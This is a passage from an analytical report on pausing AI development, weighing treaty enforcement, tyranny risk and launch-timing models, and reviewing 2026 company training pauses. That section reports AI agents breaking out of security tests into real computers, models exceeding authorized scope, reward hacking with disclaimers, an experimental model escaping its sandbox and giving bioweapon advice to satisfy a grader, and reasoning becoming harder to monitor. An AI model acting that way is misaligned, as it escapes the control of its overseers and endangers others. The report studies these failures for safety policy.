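The draft sets no end date for the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift it once researchers had a track record of solving AI safety problems over several years, experts agreed that their methods worked, and the world had strong controls on misuse. A single cautious project under global monitoring would then build superintelligence. They think this could take decades. In their view, a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that allows a much longer one in case the problem is very hard.

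These conditions are vague, and no rule requires the council to lift the ban when researchers meet them. Both members must agree to any change, so either could keep the ban in place. A country may leave with a year's notice, but it must first surrender or destroy its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The others could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work.

A small country would therefore find it almost impossible to leave the ban, but the United States or China could leave much more easily, because anyone who bombed their data centres would risk a nuclear war. This makes the ban more likely to collapse than to last forever. The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a whole class of nuclear missiles also had no end date, and the United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

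### The fear of a lasting tyranny

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, wrote the best-known essay on how a tyranny could become permanent, *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). The regimes of Stalin and Mao softened after the two men died because their successors had less appetite for terror. People living under these regimes could also see that people in freer countries lived better. Caplan feared that new technology could stop succession from weakening a regime, for example by keeping a dictator alive for centuries or by letting officials screen out potential rebels. A world government could leave no freer countries for comparison. He estimated a roughly 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand, and he suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

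In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom described how far surveillance might have to go if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Police could prevent disaster only by stopping people before they acted, so he imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, with computers checking the recordings and alerting officers to anything suspicious. He thought the system would be affordable but did not recommend building it, and he warned that even if its builders meant well, their successors could use it for tyranny.

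Peter Thiel, a technology investor and an early donor to MIRI, fears the campaign against existential risks more than the risks themselves. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times*, he argued that talk of such risks leads people to accept a single world government, and he compared the ruler who would exploit that talk to the Antichrist. The worry does not depend on the theology, since frightened people do grant powers they would otherwise refuse. But Thiel also co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and police forces, and somebody could misuse that software even without a world government.

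### Whether enforcement would stay narrow

The draft agreement would require much less surveillance than Bostrom's tags. Data centres are large, hot and expensive, so inspectors can monitor them without listening to private conversations. Most people would notice only that their chatbots had stopped improving. Building superhuman AI still takes rare equipment, unlike making the bombs in Bostrom's example, and the research ban is meant to keep it that way. If that ban failed and dangerous training became possible on home computers, governments would have to either abandon the agreement or monitor everyone.

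Scher and colleagues want the ban to begin before anyone trains a dangerous system, because governments could then concentrate on controlling training. Once such a system existed, they would also have to control what people did with it, which would take more invasive checks. Bostrom's advice to move quickly and pause at the end would make the pause more useful for safety research but harder to enforce without intruding on people.

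Defenders of a ban also point out that the world has controlled dangerous technology before without creating a world state. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses about 1,400 cameras to help monitor more than 700 nuclear sites. Countries have verifiably destroyed most of the 97 chemical weapons plants they declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Neither system has given an international body control over a country's politics.

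This is good evidence that inspectors can do a limited job, but nuclear controls did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. Humanity survived those failures. However, Scher and colleagues believe that a single unauthorized superintelligence could kill everyone, so their ban would need stricter enforcement than nuclear weapons have ever had. We cannot infer from the nuclear record that stricter enforcement would be equally harmless. Even the existing controls have led to air strikes, on Iraq in 1998 and on Iran in 2025.

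Caplan's argument is somewhat reassuring here, because he feared a single regime with no countries outside it, and the agreement would leave every country with its own government, police and press. The United States and China would remain rivals, each looking for signs that the other was abusing its position. A dissident could still flee abroad, although an AI researcher who wanted to continue banned work would have nowhere to go. The danger would grow if the two governments became allies or if one dominated the other, because no one inside the council would then oppose it.

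Scher and colleagues reply that racing to build superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny than a ban. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. A ban would give countries time to decide who should control it and how.

That argument works best for people who think obedient superintelligence is achievable soon. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, in which case no company could use it to rule the world. Someone who shares their view can weigh the ban's own risk of tyranny only against the risk of extinction or a worthless future. Concentrated power would also be a problem again when the ban ended, because whoever ran the single approved project would have the same chance to rule the world that the company would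 have had.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom's 2026 paper lists many ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could leave the world worse off. For example, if careful countries stop, AI development may move to careless ones or continue in secret. If a ban exempts national security, development may move to the armed forces, who would keep it secret, put more effort into weapons and perhaps do less to make AI safe. Leaders could then use military AI to seize power. Scher and colleagues want military data centres to accept monitoring, but would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive ones. That concession could make the agreement acceptable to generals, but it could also help them hide banned work.

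An agreement could also increase distrust. Each side might cheat because it suspected the other of cheating, and accusations could lead to open conflict. Even calling for a pause could persuade governments that AI matters strategically and that they should build it faster.

Other dangers come from domestic politics. If governments halt AI development too early and seem to gain nothing, people may refuse to halt it later, when it would help more. If campaigners demand a pause, governments ignore them and no disaster follows, people may not listen to the next warning. Governments may respond with rules that require a lot of paperwork without reducing the real risks. Companies may unite against safety researchers, and some campaigners may turn to violence. A long halt could cause a recession and make people more inclined to fight over what they have. It would also leave them exposed to dangers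 that better AI might have reduced. Chips and algorithms that accumulated in the meantime could make the eventual launch more abrupt.

Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these harms is, and he accepts that campaigns for a pause might do some good, for instance by attracting money for safety research. Listing possible harms is not enough to establish that a pause would be a mistake, since anyone could write a similar list about racing. The list is mainly useful for identifying what a good pause would have to avoid.

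The last danger Bostrom lists is that a temporary pause becomes permanent. Officials could keep postponing the launch, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water for another minute. This could happen even if nobody was weak-willed. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy and in their fifties, and prefer to wait a few decades. When those decades have passed, their replacements will have the same reason to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent this, but an international body with wide discretion over timing would face no competitors.

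An agreement could guard against this by lapsing every ten years unless its members renewed it. But then either government could end the ban by refusing to renew when it thought it could win a race. Scher and colleagues instead propose that the ban continue until both governments agree to change it.

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause, which differ in who imposes them and what could bring them to an end.

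| Kind of pause | What would end it | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer waits | Competitors catch up | Too short, since leads are now a few months at most |
| One government imposes a halt | The government changes its mind | Bureaucracy, a shift to military work, leaders seizing power, and lasting too long |
| Countries agree on a ban | Members agree to lift it, or the agreement breaks down | Permanent abandonment of advanced AI, or world tyranny if enforcement is tight; cheating if it is loose |

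He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on safety work, because the wait ends by itself and nobody needs new powers to enforce it. Some companies paused briefly in 2026. An international ban has the advantage over a national one that it could also cover military work if inspections were good. But loose enforcement leaves AI in the hands of the least cooperative countries, while tight enforcement creates an authority that could turn oppressive.

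Bostrom also suggests a middle course if the United States and China are equally advanced in AI and dangerous systems are about to appear. Both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. This would need a much smaller enforcement system than the MIRI draft. But it would not stop a third country for long, and it would add little safety if researchers needed decades.

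### Weighing a risk of tyranny against a risk of failure

An example devised for this report shows how much depends on the nature of the tyranny. Suppose that each year of a worldwide ban cuts the risk of failure by one percentage point but adds half a point to the chance that the enforcers set up a world tyranny. Suppose also that a good future is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and that waiting causes no other losses. Out of 1,000 possible futures, a year of the ban then turns ten failures into good futures and five good futures into tyrannies.

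If a tyranny is worth 0, the same as a worthless future, the ban is worth having, because it gains ten good futures and loses five. If people under the tyranny still have lives half as good as they might have been, the loss is only two and a half. The ban breaks even when the tyranny is worth −1, as far below a worthless future as a good future is above it. If the tyranny is worse than that, each year of the ban does more harm than good.

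Tyrannies also end, and the table assumes that one that ends early gives way to a good future and takes up a negligible share of it. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the expected value of the future from one year of the ban.

| Value of a permanent tyranny | No tyranny ends early | Half end early | Nine in ten end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.75 | +0.88 | +0.98 |
| 0 | +0.5 | +0.75 | +0.95 |
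| −1 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| −3 | −1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| −9 | −4 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

The lower rows apply to someone who agrees with Caplan that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Whether that person should oppose the ban depends on how likely a tyranny is to last, which the columns show. If nine out of ten tyrannies would collapse, much as the worst regimes of the twentieth century collapsed or at least softened, the risk of even a horrifying one does not outweigh the gain in safety. If new technology made every tyranny permanent, the ban would be a disaster.

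The columns matter only to someone who cares about later generations. A sixty-year tyranny is brief in a future of a billion years, but many people now alive would spend the rest of their lives under it, so its eventual collapse matters little on the person-affecting view. A worthless successor that kept those people healthy might not count as a loss to them. Someone who holds this view could therefore reject the ban even where every number in the table is positive.

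The risk cannot keep falling by one point a year, since a 10% risk would then reach zero in a decade. If it instead falls by a tenth of its current level each year, and a tyranny is as bad as a failure, governments should lift the ban when the risk reaches 5%, because another year would remove only half a point. That takes about seven years from a starting risk of 10%, and about 28 from 90%, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. A person can therefore support a ban of a few years but oppose one lasting decades without thinking tyranny any worse than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

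The half point is invented, and nobody has a good way to measure it. Caplan's 5% over a thousand years averages 0.005 points a year, a hundredth of that figure, though he was also guessing and was not considering this ban. If a ban added ten times his yearly average, governments could keep it until the risk fell to 0.5%. From a starting risk of 10%, that would take about 28 years instead of seven.

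## The training pauses of 2026, and whether waiting yields better successors

The leading American AI companies held back some of their own work in 2026, though no treaty required it. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a security test and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August under new security rules, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

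On 31 August, Anthropic reported a similar pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computers in three security tests. For several weeks it stopped training new models in the riskier of its environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises and is scored on. Most of that training had resumed by the announcement.

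Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. At the end of that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its flagship model, because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

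On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable.

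Many people in the industry want a slowdown that covers every company. In late July, 1,134 employees of the leading companies, including Amodei, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace AI deliberately (Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

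Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time well. He wanted companies to take long enough to make each model safe, with outsiders checking that they had done so, but he was not asking anyone to stop training.

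Outsiders could not check the November delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The newsletter still accepts that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

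### What the companies did with the time

Waiting could make a good successor more likely in three ways. Researchers could find better methods of shaping what an AI wants. They could learn whether it has experiences and whether its aims are worthwhile. And people could build better institutions for deciding whether to hand over control, and to what.

The companies spent much of their time keeping their present systems from breaking out. OpenAI isolated its research computers from the internet and from each other, and extended automatic monitoring to all training and testing in which its strongest models use tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. If it flags a serious breach and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they are expected to stop the activity. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and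 related work in the spring. By December it had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was moving over 100 more staff to safety and security, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

Better security makes any longer delay more useful, since researchers can study a dangerous system only while it stays in the laboratory. But security works equally well whether the system's aims are good or worthless.

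The companies did some work on shaping their models' aims. OpenAI changed its training rewards to discourage cheating and dishonesty at more stages. Anthropic had started earlier. In February it threw away three days of one model's training because the model had learned to game a reward for honesty by piling on disclaimers. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month while engineers rebuilt the system, and it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults.

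In August, neither company listed any work on whether its models feel anything or whether their aims have value. Anthropic has run a research programme on the possible welfare of its models since 2025, but that programme did not depend on a pause, and nobody has a test that could settle the question.

Progress on institutions has been modest. Anthropic now works with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have the same sort of access as employees and can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei also published an outline for a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and limits on the pace of development. These measures concern whether a company can safely build its next model, and none of them could settle whether humanity should have an AI successor.

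OpenAI now opposes having an AI successor. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. So the company is using its pauses to make AI that serves people more dependably. A system that never exceeded its authority would never take over by accident, which lowers the risk of failure. But its obedience is little evidence of what it would do if someone gave it control of a galaxy.

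### Evidence that the time made AI safer

OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the security exam behind the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers told a model to develop attacks in a simulated copy of the exam and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security system. A model that went after those targets was cheating instead of solving its task. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56% of tests with its usual safeguards switched off, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

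This is a large improvement, but the pause probably accounts for only part of it. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed its pretraining months before July. Even with a result of zero, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* tests, for example 3% after 100. OpenAI also designed the test after the break-in, to catch a fault it already knew about.

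The trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra is a further reason for caution. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model, largely because it stayed within its authorized scope, but the next version did not reliably do so. If good behaviour in one model doesn't carry over to the next, researchers have to produce it again each time, and an extra year of work on today's systems may do little to make the first superhuman one behave well.

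Anthropic has better evidence that time spent on training environments affects what models become. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. They then tested it in simulations modelled partly on the summer's break-ins. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. The researchers ran the same security simulations on the model from before this training and on several of Anthropic's public models, and none behaved as badly.

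The two versions of the model differed only in the extra training, so the experiment is good evidence that faulty environments can cause this behaviour. It also suggests that Anthropic's month of repairs was worthwhile. But the researchers chose the worst environments, so the experiment exaggerates the effect of the faults in an ordinary mixture of environments. The repairs also missed some faults, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed genuine warnings as false alarms.

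A model does not acquire worthwhile aims just because it stops cheating, much as a schoolboy who stops copying answers may still want only high marks. Developers who remove the fault have shown that they can influence what a system pursues. This is a necessary step towards a good successor, but it does not show that they know what the system should pursue.

Companies hope that AI will speed up this research. In August, Anthropic reported on its automated alignment researchers, AI agents that do safety research themselves. A company can run thousands of copies of such an agent, so failure risk might fall far faster than it would with human researchers alone. But agents can show that they have succeeded only on problems whose answers people can check, such as whether a new training method reduces cheating, and nobody can check an answer to whether a mind feels pain. The agents may also have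 some of the faults they are studying, so people would need a way to check their work without trusting them.

Meanwhile, one of the main ways developers catch misbehaviour, reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found this with Astra, and its leaders said in November that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Developers can also weaken this monitoring themselves. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its real thinking.

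Even with perfect monitoring, researchers would learn more about a successor's plans than about its worth. They would learn something important if a model wrote "I will copy myself to another computer" in its notes, but very little if it wrote "I am enjoying this", because the model picked up such phrases from human writers.

These findings don't give a figure for safety progress, *r*, because the methods improved while the systems they have to control became more powerful. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI is helping. The risk that the next launch fails could therefore rise even in a year of excellent safety research, whereas Bostrom's formula for the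 best waiting time assumes that it falls.

### Whether a year or two is enough

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster isn't fixed, so waiting can do more than postpone the same risk. He says the risk depends on how carefully people train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. He thinks the right choices could make the risk very small.

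He also explains why he wants to slow down now when he saw little point in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their faults would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Present models can do these things, and researchers can learn much from them. This argument is good for research into AI's aims but weaker for institutions. Governments did not need a powerful model to work out how inspectors might verify a slowdown, and the July letter asked them to begin that work only after three more years had passed.

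Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks a slowdown of a year or two is far too short. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks countries would probably have to slow down together. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

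The disagreement is mostly about *r*. The table is based on an assumed 20% risk of failure for a launch today, with the risk falling by the same proportion every year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk after six weeks | Risk after two years | Time until the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.8% | 16.2% | 28 years |
| 50% | 18.5% | 5% | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 15.3% | 0.2% | 1.3 years |

Two years would be enough for Amodei's purposes if the risk fell by half or more each year, but if it falls by a tenth a year, Lifland is right. The evidence from 2026 doesn't show who is right, because it concerns how often current models misbehave in tests, and nobody knows how that relates to the chance that a superhuman model would ruin everything.

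Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful engineering will make the risk acceptable. He agrees that careless developers can make things much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that the same approach will work for superintelligence. An aircraft maker can reduce crashes through careful work because it already knows how to build a plane that flies. Developers may lack that kind of basic knowledge about minds smarter than their own.

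Even slow progress in reducing the risk can justify a short wait. At Bostrom's figure for daily deaths, delaying every cure by six weeks would mean about seven million more deaths, a little under 0.1% of the people now alive. If a failed launch would kill everyone, the delay saves lives on average if it cuts the risk by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. If the risk falls by 10% a year, a six-week delay cuts it by nearly a quarter of a point. This calculation assumes that worldwide progress towards superhuman AI also slips by six weeks, but when one company pauses alone, its rivals keep working.

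### Rivals and accumulated hardware

Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead. If the company waits much longer, a competitor launches instead, perhaps with less care, and people don't even get a later launch date.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that would each prefer that everyone slow down, but are each better off racing whatever the others do, so they all race. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that a developer who stopped alone would leave AI development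 to others.

Suppose a careful company could launch now with a 15% risk of failure, or wait and bring its risk down to 10%. A careless rival would launch with a 30% risk. If waiting gives the rival a chance *s* of launching first, the average risk after waiting is 10% + *s* × 20%. Waiting reduces the average risk as long as *s* is below 25%. If waiting brings the careful company's own risk down only to 14%, *s* has to be below about 6%.

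The events of 2026 suggest that a company that pauses alone loses less than the companies had feared. In August, OpenAI paused days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue without slowing down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of that month Anthropic had disclosed pauses of its own, and in November it delayed a whole generation of models. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches warns that index funds had to buy the stock that day, but still takes the rise as a sign that investors did not see a six-week delay as a cost. Six weeks may be too short to matter.

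Growth in computing power is another reason to think that a pause might only delay AI successors. While companies hold back their large training runs, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding more efficient methods. If methods keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the same chips would achieve nine times as much after a two-year halt. If the number of chips also doubled each year, the first run after the halt could be effectively 36 times as powerful as the last one before it. Developers would then skip the intermediate systems from which they could have learned what goes wrong.

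Anthropic's delay shows how this could happen on a small scale. The company continues its smaller experiments while it waits, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time. Researchers will apply what they learn to the large run when it starts.

The danger of a leap depends on how the halt ends. If governments or companies raised the limit on training in steps, and studied the new systems at each step, the extra chips would not have to cause a leap. Companies would also order fewer chips if they expected a long halt. A strict limit on research would slow the improvement in methods too, though it would need the kind of policing that makes a worldwide ban worrying. The danger is greatest if a halt stops only large training runs and ends suddenly, because some competitor will then want to use all the extra chips and better methods at once.

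### Whether human values would stay the same

Waiting also gives people's values time to change. The economist Robin Hanson argues that our descendants will have values we would find strange or repellent, whether or not they are machines. A Roman senator would have disliked much of what we believe. On this view, people who fear that AI will have alien values are often just afraid of the future, and only an extremely powerful government could stop values from changing.

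Hanson also worries about where human values are heading. Cultures used to compete, and those with ruinous customs shrank or disappeared. He thinks the world now has fewer distinct cultures and weaker competition between them, so harmful habits can spread unchecked. His main example is falling birth rates. If he is right, a civilization that waits for centuries might be smaller, poorer and less able to choose a good successor than it is today.

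Value drift is a serious objection to waiting for centuries, but a weak one to Amodei's extra year or two. People's values changed too little between 2024 and 2026 for anyone to call the later population a different civilization. Drift among humans also has limits that may not apply to machines. The Roman senator's descendants can feel pain, fall in love and get bored, and nobody has to wonder whether they are conscious. If values will drift anyway, people have some reason to prefer the kind they know.

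Barnett's objection is nearly the opposite of Hanson's, because he worries that human values might stay fixed. A delay would give people time to build AI that does exactly what they want, and people support factory farms and care little about minds unlike their own. Obedient AI could then preserve those preferences for as long as civilization lasts. Cautious people say that a small chance of a worthless future outweighs the minor harm of waiting. By the same reasoning, a small chance of locking in poor values would outweigh the minor harm of moving faster.

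Barnett offers this as a mirror image of the usual case for delay, to show that ignorance supports both equally. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because humans have improved their values under pressure from each other, as when they abolished slavery and gave women the vote. Later generations can do the same as long as no one has the power to prevent it. A handover to a successor with worthless aims would permanently end that process.

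But Barnett is right that time alone doesn't protect that process. If a handful of people spent the wait perfecting AI that obeyed only them, they might be able to make their own values permanent. OpenAI's proposed cap on superintelligence would look like a mild version of this to someone who thinks AI could become wiser than we are. The proposal describes the limits as evolving, though, so later generations might loosen them. Whether a delay entrenches anyone's values depends on who controls the AI at the end of it and whether other people can still overrule them.

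### Faggella's case for caution

Some people who want AI to take over also want to wait. Daniel Faggella, who organized the "Worthy Successor" symposium, thinks a machine needs more than power to deserve to inherit the future. He looks for consciousness and for what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep growing and developing new powers. A machine that repeated one task forever, such as filling the galaxy with paperclips, would lack autopoiesis.

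He doubts that companies racing each other will produce such a mind, and he has called for international coordination so that people can study these questions before anyone launches one. If consciousness is a flame, as he says, people should make sure the new torch will light before they put out the old one. Someone who hopes for succession therefore has more reason than most to fear a hasty launch, because it could ruin the succession.

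Faggella's position also weakens the claim that caution is only prejudice in favour of our own species, since he isn't attached to human control. Unlike Barnett, he doesn't accept that an unintended successor would probably be worth about as much as we are. He could still be wrong about what makes a successor worthy. A conscious civilization that grew without limit and was cruel to its weaker members would pass both his tests.

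His tests could also take a very long time to apply. Researchers disagree about which animals are conscious, even though animals have brains like ours and behave in familiar ways. Reaching certainty about machines might take centuries, and people would face the background risk all that time. They could settle for better evidence than they have now, such as agreement among rival theories about which designs are likely to feel something. The companies could start funding that work now, but none of the pauses in 2026 set time aside for it.

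### When a delay changes the odds

A training pause delays AI successors without making them safer unless developers use the time to fix the problems that make them dangerous. Developers also have to be willing to keep training paused if they can't fix those problems.

Delaying an AI changes the odds of a successful launch only if researchers use the time to work on whatever would make it fail, and only if what they learn still applies to the system eventually launched. OpenAI's tighter security meets the first condition for one kind of failure, a system breaking out. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra casts doubt on the second. If the fear is a worthless future, researchers also need to find out what the successor would feel and want.

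For a pause to help, safety work also has to advance faster than the technology. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a small example of how a company might arrange this. For two weeks, its staff may not use a new model to make later models more capable, but they may use it for safety and security research. A company that stopped both kinds of work would only delay its later models.

For waiting to help, careful developers must still be ahead when it ends, or the others must have slowed down too. Leads are a few months, so a single company can wait only weeks. Amodei's year or two would need agreement among American companies and at least some restraint in China, and Lifland's many years would need a treaty.

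Finally, the people in charge must be prepared to act on bad news. OpenAI restarted its largest run when its new requirements were in place, and Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if he isn't satisfied by January. Both companies rightly tied the restart to a standard instead of a date, but they set the standards themselves and decide when they have met them. If competitors pulled ahead by January, Anthropic would be judging its own safety work when it most wanted that work to be finished.

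## Whether very large stakes mean never building AI successors

On the total view, Bostrom's 2003 figures make a delay of 10 million years worthwhile if it lowers the risk of failure by one percentage point. A one-year delay looks trivial by comparison, so there always seems to be a reason to wait another year. But people who waited every year would never build AI successors, and they would lose the whole future they were trying to protect.

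The puzzle comes from confusing how much a point of safety is worth with how much delay it takes to get one. A man lost in a desert might trade his house for a litre of water, but if he finds a tap, he can drink his fill and keep the house. If researchers start with a 20% risk and remove a tenth of what remains each year, the first percentage point takes them about six months. After 28 years, only about one point of risk remains, and each further year removes less than the year before. The loss from another year's delay stays the same, so it eventually exceeds the gain.

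### Binder's two kinds of danger

In 2021, Damon Binder built a model to find the best date to launch a superintelligent system. In the model, humanity faces a background risk of extinction every year until the launch, which either succeeds and ends the danger for good or produces an unaligned system that kills everyone. The planner wants only to maximize the chance of success, so Binder ignores how pleasant the waiting years are and treats all successes as equally good.

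Waiting makes a launch safer, but it also makes it more likely that humanity dies before anyone launches. As Bostrom summarizes the result, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year. If another year's research would raise the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%, people should wait. They should launch once the gain from another year falls to about 0.1%, as it would if research could raise the chance only from 99% to 99.1%.

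Background risk also limits how long anyone should wait. At 0.1% a year, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the next 223 years. If a launch today has an 80% chance of success, waiting more than 223 years could not be better, even if the launch were then perfectly safe. Binder concludes that a society whose background risk never falls below some fixed level should eventually launch, however dangerous the launch, because otherwise something else is certain to destroy it.

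Binder's stopping condition can mislead if safety improves in jumps. Suppose the risk will stay at 20% unless a breakthrough in 30 years cuts it to 1%. Another year of research wouldn't lower the risk, so under the condition people should launch now. But with a background risk of 0.1% a year, they should wait if the breakthrough has more than about a 13% chance of happening. He notes himself that a launch date can be better than those just before and after it but worse than one much further away.

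He also points out that few decision-makers care only about humanity as a whole. A nuclear war could destroy a government and leave survivors elsewhere, so a government that fears one faces a higher yearly danger than humanity does and would accept a riskier launch. This could make safety research backfire. Suppose a threatened government will launch once the risk is below 9%, while humanity would do best to wait until it is below 1%. If researchers published a method that cut the risk from 12% to 8%, the government might launch at once, whereas everyone would have kept waiting without the method.

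Rivalry makes this worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two governments. Time spent on safety research makes success more likely, but a government that takes too long may come second. The paper leaves the value of the option to wait for later work. Binder's model gives that value for a single planner with no rivals.

### A general rule for when to launch

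Background risk is only one source of loss from waiting. This report therefore generalizes Binder's condition by replacing background risk with *k*, the share of the value at stake that is lost, for any reason, by delaying a year.

If failure risk *p* falls at a rate *r*, another year of waiting lowers it by about *r* × *p*. The same year loses *k* × (1 − *p*), because only a successful launch has any value to lose. People should stop waiting when the two are equal, which happens when:

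*p* = *k*/(*k* + *r*)

Binder's own answer has this form when the background risk is constant. The highest risk at which Bostrom would launch at once for an infinitely good life also has this form, and it gives the 34% in his discounted example.

Suppose the risk today is 20% and falls by 10% a year, which makes *r* about 0.105. If *k* is one in a billion, people should wait about 160 years before launching, until the risk reaches about one in 100 million. If background risk makes *k* 0.1%, they should wait about 29 years, until the risk reaches 0.9%. Bostrom's 2026 model, in which the loss comes from the deaths of people now alive, gives a wait of eight months. The table shows the wait from a 20% risk for these cases and for a government that faces a yearly danger of 1%.

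| What a year of waiting loses | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion (mainly unused starlight) | 1,440 years | 160 years | 27 years |
| 0.1% | 79 years | 29 years | 7 years |
| 1% (a threatened government) | launch now | 8 years | 4 years |
| 2.5% (deaths of people now alive, Bostrom's formula) | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |

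Every wait in the table is finite. The size of the future has little effect on the length of the wait, because the risk falls by a constant proportion each year. If the future were ten times longer, *k* would be ten times smaller, and the wait in the 10% column would grow by only about 22 years. Using Ord's figure for the share of galaxies that move out of reach each year, one part in five billion, makes the wait about 175 years instead of 160. A starting risk of 99% instead of 20% adds another 15 years. The speed of safety research matters much more, as the first row shows.

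The 160-year figure also depends on the assumption that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. In a more dangerous world, *k* is larger and the best wait is shorter.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others together. That is a reasonable guide when research is working, but under the rule the size of the AI risk matters only in combination with *r*. If the risk is 50% and nobody can reduce it, waiting achieves nothing. If it is 2% and halves every year, a short wait is well worth it at a background risk of 0.1%. McAleese adds that, during a wait, war or a stock of unused hardware could raise the risk, and methods of making people more intelligent could lower it.

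The rule counts a failed launch as worth nothing. If the unintended successor would instead be worth half as much as the intended one (a *v* of 0.5), people should accept twice the risk, and the waits of 160 and 29 years each shorten by about seven years.

### When no date is best

If *k* is zero, the rule gives no answer, because the best risk to launch at is also zero, which the risk never reaches. An immortal man with a bottle of wine that improves every year is in the same position. He would always do better to wait another year, but if he always waits he never drinks the wine, which is his worst option. A sensible man would drink it in some year when it was superb, even though waiting longer would have made it slightly better.

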